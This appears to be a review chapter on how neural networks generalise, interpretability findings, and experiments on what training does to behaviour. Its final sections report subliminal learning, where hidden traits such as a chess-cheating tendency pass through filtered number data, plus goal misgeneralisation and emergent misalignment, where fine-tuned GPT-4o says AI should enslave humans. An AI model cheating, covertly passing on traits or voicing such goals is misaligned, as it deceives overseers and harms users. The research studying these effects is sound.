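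### Training without random batches

Many researchers have credited the noise from random batches with the good performance of networks on new data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed that noise in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and computing every gradient from all 50,000 training images.

| Training | Steps | Test accuracy |
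| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer and with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| … and a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| … and a gradient penalty and double the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and a different schedule closed over half of the original gap, so much of the apparent advantage of noise came from taking more steps. The gradient penalty adds to the loss the average squared length of the gradients on small, fixed groups of images. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if its loss contained such a term. Geiping and colleagues therefore replaced the effect of the noise with a formula, but did not show that the effect is useless.

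These networks were still trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images. When ten fixed altered copies of each image replaced the random ones, training had no randomness after the start, and the network reached 95.11% accuracy. The experiment covers several image networks but only one dataset.

Other optimisers give similar results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 11 gradient methods and two others on VGG13, another image network. Every method produced a network that did far better on new data than a linear model, though some of the networks did better than others.

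### A preference for simple functions

If such different methods find good solutions, the network itself may be biased towards them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions that map seven bits to a yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so one can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimate its complexity, K, from how much a compression method shortens it.

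Researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Each simple function appeared far more often than each complex one, with probability falling roughly like 2⁻ᴷ for a function of complexity K. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. For example, there are about a thousand times as many functions of complexity 20 as of complexity 10, but each is about a thousand times less likely. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

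With the tanh activation function, larger random weights weaken the preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with a strong and a weak preference on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets. It was still about 10²⁵ times as likely to produce one of the simplest functions as an average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

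They also predicted the outcome of SGD without modelling its steps. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied such chances by the probability that random weights produce a function of each level of complexity, and the results predicted well how complex the functions found by SGD were. So in this small system, SGD behaves much like guessing random weights until some fit the examples.

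The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* reports that in simple networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger random weights again led to more complex functions and more errors. These systems are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence rests on an analogy with the seven-bit case. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks work at all. They do not claim to explain why one well-trained network beats another, and they allow that SGD may add useful preferences of its own. Changing the preference in their method also changes SGD's starting weights, so the two influences are hard to separate.

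### What optimisers change

Two optimisers can produce networks that have the same test accuracy but differ in other ways. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed, a habit carried over from convex problems, where every method reaches the same minimum loss.

The main example compares Shampoo with SGD and AdamW. Unlike Adam, Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight affects the slopes of others. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each task when its test error was lowest. The networks trained with Shampoo did better across all three tasks because they had forgotten less of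 the earlier tasks. The activity of their hidden units also varied in fewer directions, even when training began from the same weights.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo avoids wasteful movement and so leaves more room for later tasks. They present these examples as close to thought experiments, and the networks are tiny. But the difference in forgetting would not have shown up in accuracy on one test set, which many comparisons of optimisers rely on. Similar accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that two solutions are alike.

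### Whether simplicity is an explanation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results do not require a special theory of deep learning. A model can be flexible enough to represent almost anything and still have a "soft" preference for some solutions over others. Linear models can also show double descent and can fit their training data perfectly without doing worse on new data, and Wilson says established theory already covers both.

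One established result shows how. Before seeing any data, assign each possible model a code of K bits, with no code being the beginning of another. With 95% probability, every model's error rate on new data then exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

With 50,000 training examples, a model that can be described in 1,000 bits can do at most 8 percentage points worse on new data than on the training data. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. At that length the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The same flexible set of models can therefore have a useful guarantee for real labels and none for random ones, which explains much of what was puzzling about the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

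Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that "simple" has no fixed meaning for an individual model. The bound above holds for any code, even one that gives strange functions the shortest codes. The number of parameters is no better a measure. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but there are sets of points of any size on which they can match every pattern of labels with the right choice of α.

The size of the weights also depends on how the inputs are described. In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, if the second input is recorded in a unit ten times as large, its value becomes 0.2 and the least-norm solution becomes (4.81, 0.96). The prediction for the new input (1, 0) then changes from 1 to 4.81, although only the unit has changed. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a preference for small norms or short descriptions explains good performance only if we also assume that the task suits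 that preference. This objection seems right, but it is compatible with Mingard's experiment, which tested that assumption by varying the target. Mingard and colleagues also report similar results with other measures of complexity.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how quickly the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. In many models this volume is roughly proportional to εᵏ, apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent k is called the learning coefficient (usually written λ). For the loss w₁² + w₂², which has a single minimum, k is 1. For (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², which is lowest along a whole line, k is ½, so a much larger volume of weights has a loss near the minimum. Ordinary statistical models have a coefficient of half the number of parameters, but in neural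 networks it can be far smaller, because many different weights give the same function. Watanabe proved that, for Bayesian learning from n examples, the expected excess error on new data is about k/n when the model can represent the true distribution. The coefficient does not depend on how one labels the weights, which partly answers the objection about descriptions. But the theorem covers an average over all weights that explain the data well, not a run of gradient descent, and for large networks researchers can only estimate the coefficient near the weights they have.

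### Rule, architecture, data and start

The data have the most obvious influence on which solution training finds. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels and kept the same architecture, update rule and settings, the networks went from useful to no better than chance.

The other three are harder to separate. In the experiment with the digits 0 and 7, guessing weights without using gradients scored 82.8%, compared with about 50% for a coin flip, so the architecture and 16 labelled images were enough for most of the improvement over chance. SGD added 13.5 points from a standard start but less than one point from large starting weights. Its contribution depended almost entirely on where it started, so it can't be assigned a fixed share.

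The starting weights matter in large models as well. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* takes a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, makes many copies with random noise added to the weights, keeps the copies that do best on a task and combines their answers by majority vote. It then trains one model to imitate the vote and repeats the process. The result solved 92.9% of the problems in a school mathematics test, more than standard reinforcement learning methods achieved with the same amount of computation. Random guessing works at this scale because pretraining has moved the weights to a region with many good solutions nearby. Pretraining itself used gradients, and nobody can guess a language model's weights from scratch to see how much of its behaviour would have appeared without gradients.

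## Taking trained networks apart

Networks with the same accuracy may calculate their answers in different ways. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the calculation from a network's weights and internal activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is needed because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Researchers in this field look for circuits, parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable calculation. A regular pattern in the activity may suggest a circuit, but the pattern may not affect the network's output, so researchers test it by intervening. In an ablation, they replace the activity of one part with zero or with its average and check whether performance suffers. They can also remove everything except the proposed circuit and check whether the network still performs well. Or they can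 insert activity recorded on a different input and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

The networks in this section are mostly transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Attention layers then move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary hidden units process each position separately. A final matrix gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is the most probable.

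### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a transformer with one attention layer and 512 hidden units. It had learned addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using AdamW and full batches, and tested it on the rest.

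The algorithm they found is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12 hours, where 8 + 6 = 2.

1. Each number becomes an angle, at 30° per hour, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. The network combines these four values with two identities from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°.
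3. Every possible answer has an angle C of its own and receives the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

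The network's designers did not supply any of this trigonometry. The first sign of it was that the embeddings, attention and hidden units all varied in waves as the input numbers increased. To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced each of 433 of the 512 hidden units with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, which raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles from the logits raised the loss significantly, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The final layer reads the hidden units along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability.

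Few explanations of a trained network have passed tests this strict. But the network is tiny, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

The network soon classified all its training pairs correctly, but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of steps. After about 10,000 steps, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Unlike the plateaus in deep linear networks, it happens when the training loss is already close to zero.

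Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss keeps only the five circles in the logits, so it shows how well the new algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those circles removed, and shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
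| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training pairs. In the second, it builds the trigonometric algorithm and relies on it more and more, although neither the training loss nor the test loss shows this. The memorised answers still distort the output on new pairs. In the third phase, weight decay removes the memorised answers, because the trigonometric algorithm can fit the training data with smaller weights. The test loss drops only in this phase.

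Experiments with other settings support this role for weight decay. With less weight decay, the jump came much later, and with no weight decay or other regularisation it did not come at all. There was also no delay when the network had enough training pairs, because training and test loss fell together.

Researchers can compute these measures only once they know which five circles the finished network uses, so they cannot use them as a warning during a first training run. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

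### Two algorithms for the same task

Networks trained on this task do not all learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found at least two algorithms. One is the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

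On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so the point halfway between them is in the direction of 210°. Twice 210° is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2. For any other pair that adds up to 2, the halfway point lies on the same line through the centre. For 1 + 1, for example, it is at 30°, directly opposite 210°. The network only has to work out which line the point is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

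The method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point for 8 and 2 is the centre, and so is the one for 9 and 3, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give weak signals. In formulas, the two algorithms score an answer like this:

- Clock: cos(A + B − C)
- Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

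The extra factor distinguishes Pizza networks from Clock networks, because it should make the score of the correct answer depend on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to weight all positions equally. When they reduced its embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because different circles fail on different pairs of inputs. A standard transformer, whose attention could vary, behaved like a Clock network.

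Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to which operations each architecture can do easily. The Clock multiplies values that come from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLUs can produce. They mixed fixed and variable attention in different proportions and found a sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed a larger share of variable attention before they learned the Clock.

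Both types of network reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs after training with the same update rule on the same training set. Many other networks reached it without using either algorithm. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along lines or complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

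These figures cast doubt on the claim in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) that embeddings made of a few waves are a universal property of networks that have grokked this task. The claim is based on three networks, each trained from one random start, so "common" would be a safer word than "universal". Waves do appear in quite different systems, however. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

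### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that the model does this by running something like gradient descent in its layers. If so, training by a simple rule would have produced a network that contains a version of that rule.

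The proposal relies on a piece of algebra. Suppose the prompt gives the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, then asks for the output that goes with 3. One way to answer is to train the one-weight model from w = 0 on half the average squared error. The slope is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6)/2 = −7.5, so one step with η = 0.4 takes w to 3, and the prediction is 9.

An attention layer can get the same result without ever storing w. It compares the new input with each example's input by multiplying them, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then uses these products to weight the examples' outputs, and adds up: 3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45. Multiplying by η/2 = 0.2 gives 9. In general, one gradient step from zero on N examples leads to the prediction

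(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

for a new input x. This is a sum of stored values yᵢ, weighted by how well x matches each stored xᵢ, and a simplified form of attention computes exactly such sums. The simplification leaves out the softmax, a step that normally turns the match scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of simplified attention on a stream of random linear regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained weights matched the constructed ones, apart from a rescaling. The trained layer also made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but closely matched a variant that also corrects for curvature. Restoring the softmax made the match worse.

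The networks in these experiments were trained on regression problems laid out as examples and a question, whereas language models train on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) examined whether the idea carries over to LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, and found several mismatches.

Prompting differs from gradient descent in how much the order of the examples matters. A gradient step on a full batch gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their gradients. But LLaMA-7B's answers changed when the same eight examples appeared in a different order in the prompt, and they changed more than those of copies fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. The model's ten most probable tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples than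 between two prompts with the examples reordered. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a test of sorting news articles by topic, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512, and the latter is roughly what prompting achieved with a few.

Shen and colleagues also note that the constructed matrices consist almost entirely of zeros, unlike LLaMA's. This argument seems weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and matrices without zeros can have those products. The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't test the construction directly either. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their models until they converged, whereas the construction takes one step per layer on a small model hidden inside the large one. They tried two likely locations for that hidden model and acknowledge that they could not search every possible location.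 They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

Later ablations in language models point to a different mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two kinds of attention head, the units that make up an attention layer. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. Function-vector heads pass on a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". The researchers switched off heads of each kind, leaving out those that scored highly as both. According to the summary in *When Context Sticks* (2026), larger models relied mainly on function-vector heads, which may develop from induction heads during training.

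On this evidence, pretrained models may mostly recognise a task they already know, whereas a gradient step would fit the model to a new one. The question is still open, and theorists continue to find algebraic parallels between in-context learning and gradient updates. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct attention weights that imitate a reinforcement-learning update when the prompt contains scored answers, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

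### Planning a rhyme

The methods used on the addition network do not scale directly to language models. A single hidden unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate the hidden units of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. The second model has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output. They treated this graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

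In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model's output was Sacramento.

Another prompt gave the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing those features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed the last word of the second line. The same intervention at any other position had no effect.

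In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for such planning in the openly available Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, boosting the features for a different rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which suggests that the plan influences the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each altered line and gave the rest to an unmodified model, which still ended the line with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The altered words therefore did not strongly set up the new ending, whereas Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku does write towards its planned word.

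Such results depend on how one defines a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions. The weaker is that a separate classifier can predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at some position. The stricter is that replacing this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme also redirects the output. The strength of the intervention matters too. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features' normal activity by seven, a value they found by trial. An intervention that large can show that the features are able to steer the output, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their usual strength. For this reason, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) includes random interventions as controls, along with steering methods that do not use the readable features.

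### Coverage and faithfulness

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. For the other poems, they cannot tell whether the model did not plan or their features did not capture the plan. The published cases are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

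Each graph also has gaps. The readable model does not reproduce the original's activity exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed, so the graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the first position. Some chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on interventions that change the original model's final output.

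A circuit's faithfulness is roughly the share of the model's performance on a task that remains when everything outside the circuit is held at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's full performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses earlier circuits built from similar features, and the ones small enough for researchers to interpret scored 0.21. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the part that researchers could interpret worked only together with a part they had not interpreted. In the addition network, by contrast, the part that researchers understood did better alone.

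More recently, researchers have extended the method to more kinds of model faster than they have closed these gaps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b, which handles images and text, but still relies on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random start. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding could lead to false confidence.

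### Why training finds a particular mechanism

Nobody could have worked out these mechanisms from the update rule. The clearest evidence is that the Clock and Pizza networks learned different mechanisms with the same rule and the same data. But once researchers know what a network has learned, they can sometimes explain why it learned that.

Dissecting networks trained on modular addition showed that waves can represent the task, but not why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier theory for describing the weights as waves from the outset, which assumes part of the answer. It starts from statistics of the training data, works out which statistics enter the largest terms of the gradient, and derives from those terms which waves come to dominate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training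 to the finished algorithm and also finds three stages of grokking, with weight decay pruning the unneeded waves. The stepwise theory of Kunin and colleagues, described earlier, predicts the order in which waves appear. All of this work came after Nanda and colleagues found the waves by inspection.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a similar account of in-context learning in a small system. Its two-layer transformers read sequences of ten possible symbols. Each sequence comes from one of K tables, which list how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. A network can predict the next symbol by recognising which table is in use and recalling it from its weights, or by counting what has followed the current symbol so far in the prompt. Counting also works for tables the network has never seen. Each method has a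 cruder version that uses only how often symbols occur.

The researchers traced a separate circuit for each of these four algorithms by cutting one connection at a time. Which one a network used depended on K and on how long it had trained. Counting took about the same time to emerge for any number of tables large enough for it to emerge at all. The recall circuit formed first when there were few tables, while counting formed first and persisted when there were many. In between, the networks learned to count and later switched to recall, losing the ability to handle new tables while their training loss continued to improve. A researcher who took such a network apart halfway through training would therefore find a different mechanism than at the end.

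Gibson and colleagues also derived how sequence length should affect when counting emerges, and confirmed the prediction on a standard transformer. They could do this because a few numbers describe their training data completely. No such description exists for the text that language models learn from, and nobody seems to have similarly derived why Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes at the line break.

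## Experiments on what training does to behaviour

Researchers can also learn about training without examining the network's internals. They change one part of the training, keep everything else the same, and compare how the finished models behave. A short calculation about gradient descent explains much of one effect found this way, called subliminal learning. Other effects surprised researchers, and their explanations are still tentative.

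### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then shows the trait too.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats, it did so in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, did so in 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

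A smaller version of the experiment uses images instead of language. A network for recognising handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit or a label, yet in the experiment by Li and colleagues it classified 75% of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights classified 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

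### The one-step calculation

Let Δ be the change that the teacher's training made to the shared starting weights. Let J be the table of slopes of the extra outputs, with a row for each output on each noise image and a column for each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's loss is half the squared length of this difference, and the gradient of that loss at the starting weights is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One gradient step therefore moves the student by

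ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this move with Δ measures how far the student goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

The right side contains a squared length, so it is never negative. Whatever the images are, the first step of imitation cannot move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. If Δ was a small gradient step on the digits, it points downhill on the digit loss, so a student that moves partly along Δ also lowers that loss. The overlap between the student's step and Δ is zero only if the teacher's training left the imitated outputs unchanged.

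This happens even in a model with three weights. The model multiplies its input by a shared weight a, then by b to get its main output and by c to get an extra output. The input is always 1 and all three weights start at 1. The teacher takes one step with η = 0.1 towards a main output of 2, which raises a and b to 1.1. Its extra output, ac, also rises to 1.1, although it wasn't trained on that output. A student with the same starting weights takes one step towards an extra output of 1.1. This raises a and c to 1.01, so its main output rises from 1 to 1.01, towards the teacher's 1.21. If the student had started with c = −1, a step towards the same target would have lowered both a and the main output to 0.79.

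The calculation relies on the same linear approximation as the theory of very wide networks and covers a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original theorem as applying locally, near the shared starting point. When the teacher has moved further from that point, the signal in its outputs is clearer at first, but a long run of imitation recovers the teacher's change less reliably.

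Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over a full training run. They trained 100 students on three extra outputs, and the students reached an average accuracy of 55% on real digits. At each step, they compared the gradient for imitation with the gradient that training on labelled digits would have given. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but the alignment was weak, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

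To test whether such a small overlap mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the overlap was positive, they subtracted the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. Accuracy dropped to 10%, but the students matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the one-step calculation causes the effect, at least in small digit networks.

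### Different starting points

With different starting weights, the student's error includes every difference between two unrelated networks, and the student's slopes need not match the teacher's, so the overlap can have either sign. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a preference passes only if teacher and student start from the same weights, because otherwise they don't share the structure that links the preference to particular numbers. Li and colleagues also call a shared start a strict prerequisite. In Cloud's experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

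The theorem guarantees transfer when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it does not rule out transfer when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for such transfer in small language models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of the students in this group.

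| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

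A shared start is therefore not necessary for transfer, though it makes a large difference. Some of the signal does not depend on the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random from the teacher's overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of same-model transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. The one-step calculation does not explain transfer between models with different starts, and nobody has yet given a similarly exact argument that does.

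Even when teacher and student start from the same language model, the result depends on details that the calculation leaves out. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest for corrections of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, and in 1% when the prompt called it Qwen.

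In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) saw transfer with optimisers such as Adam but none with plain stochastic gradient descent. This result fits the theory poorly, because the guarantee applies to plain gradient steps, and Adam's rescaling of each weight's step can turn a positive overlap into a negative one. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient steps in a small model after training all the weights at a much higher learning rate, so calling the effect an artifact seems too strong. The theorem determines the sign of the first step's overlap, but the size of the effect depends on other factors.

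Blank and colleagues also propose an explanation for which traits pass from teacher to student. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers the teacher then writes gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to an untrained model did not make it favour the animal, and those preferences did not transfer either.

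The effect is not limited to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. A student trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names, even though its training data contained neither names nor French. Both students learned from their teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the finished text.

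### Two goals with the same reward

Training data can also leave open which of several behaviours a model should learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an early example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent started each level at the left and got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

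"Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the outcome depended on which was easier for the network to learn. A short calculation was enough to show which of the equally good solutions gradient descent would reach in the two-input model of the first section, but the experimenters had to move the coin and observe the CoinRun agent to find out which behaviour it had learned.

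This kind of failure, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. More varied training levels made it less common. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply, but the designer has to think of the unwanted goal in advance.

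### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

Betley and colleagues came across a much less obvious ambiguity in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The models then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

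*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause misalignment. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depends on what the flawed code implies about the assistant that wrote it, and not on the code alone.

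One possible explanation is that the examples fit both a narrow rule ("put flaws in code") and a broad character ("an assistant that wishes its users harm"). The model has already learned a great deal about malicious characters from pretraining on human writing, so a modest change to the weights may be enough to bring one out, whereas a rule that applies only to code may require a larger change. If so, gradient descent would favour the broad character, because the experiments on simpler models established that it tends to make small changes. In the educational version, a helpful assistant could have written the same code, so the model can fit the examples without changing character.

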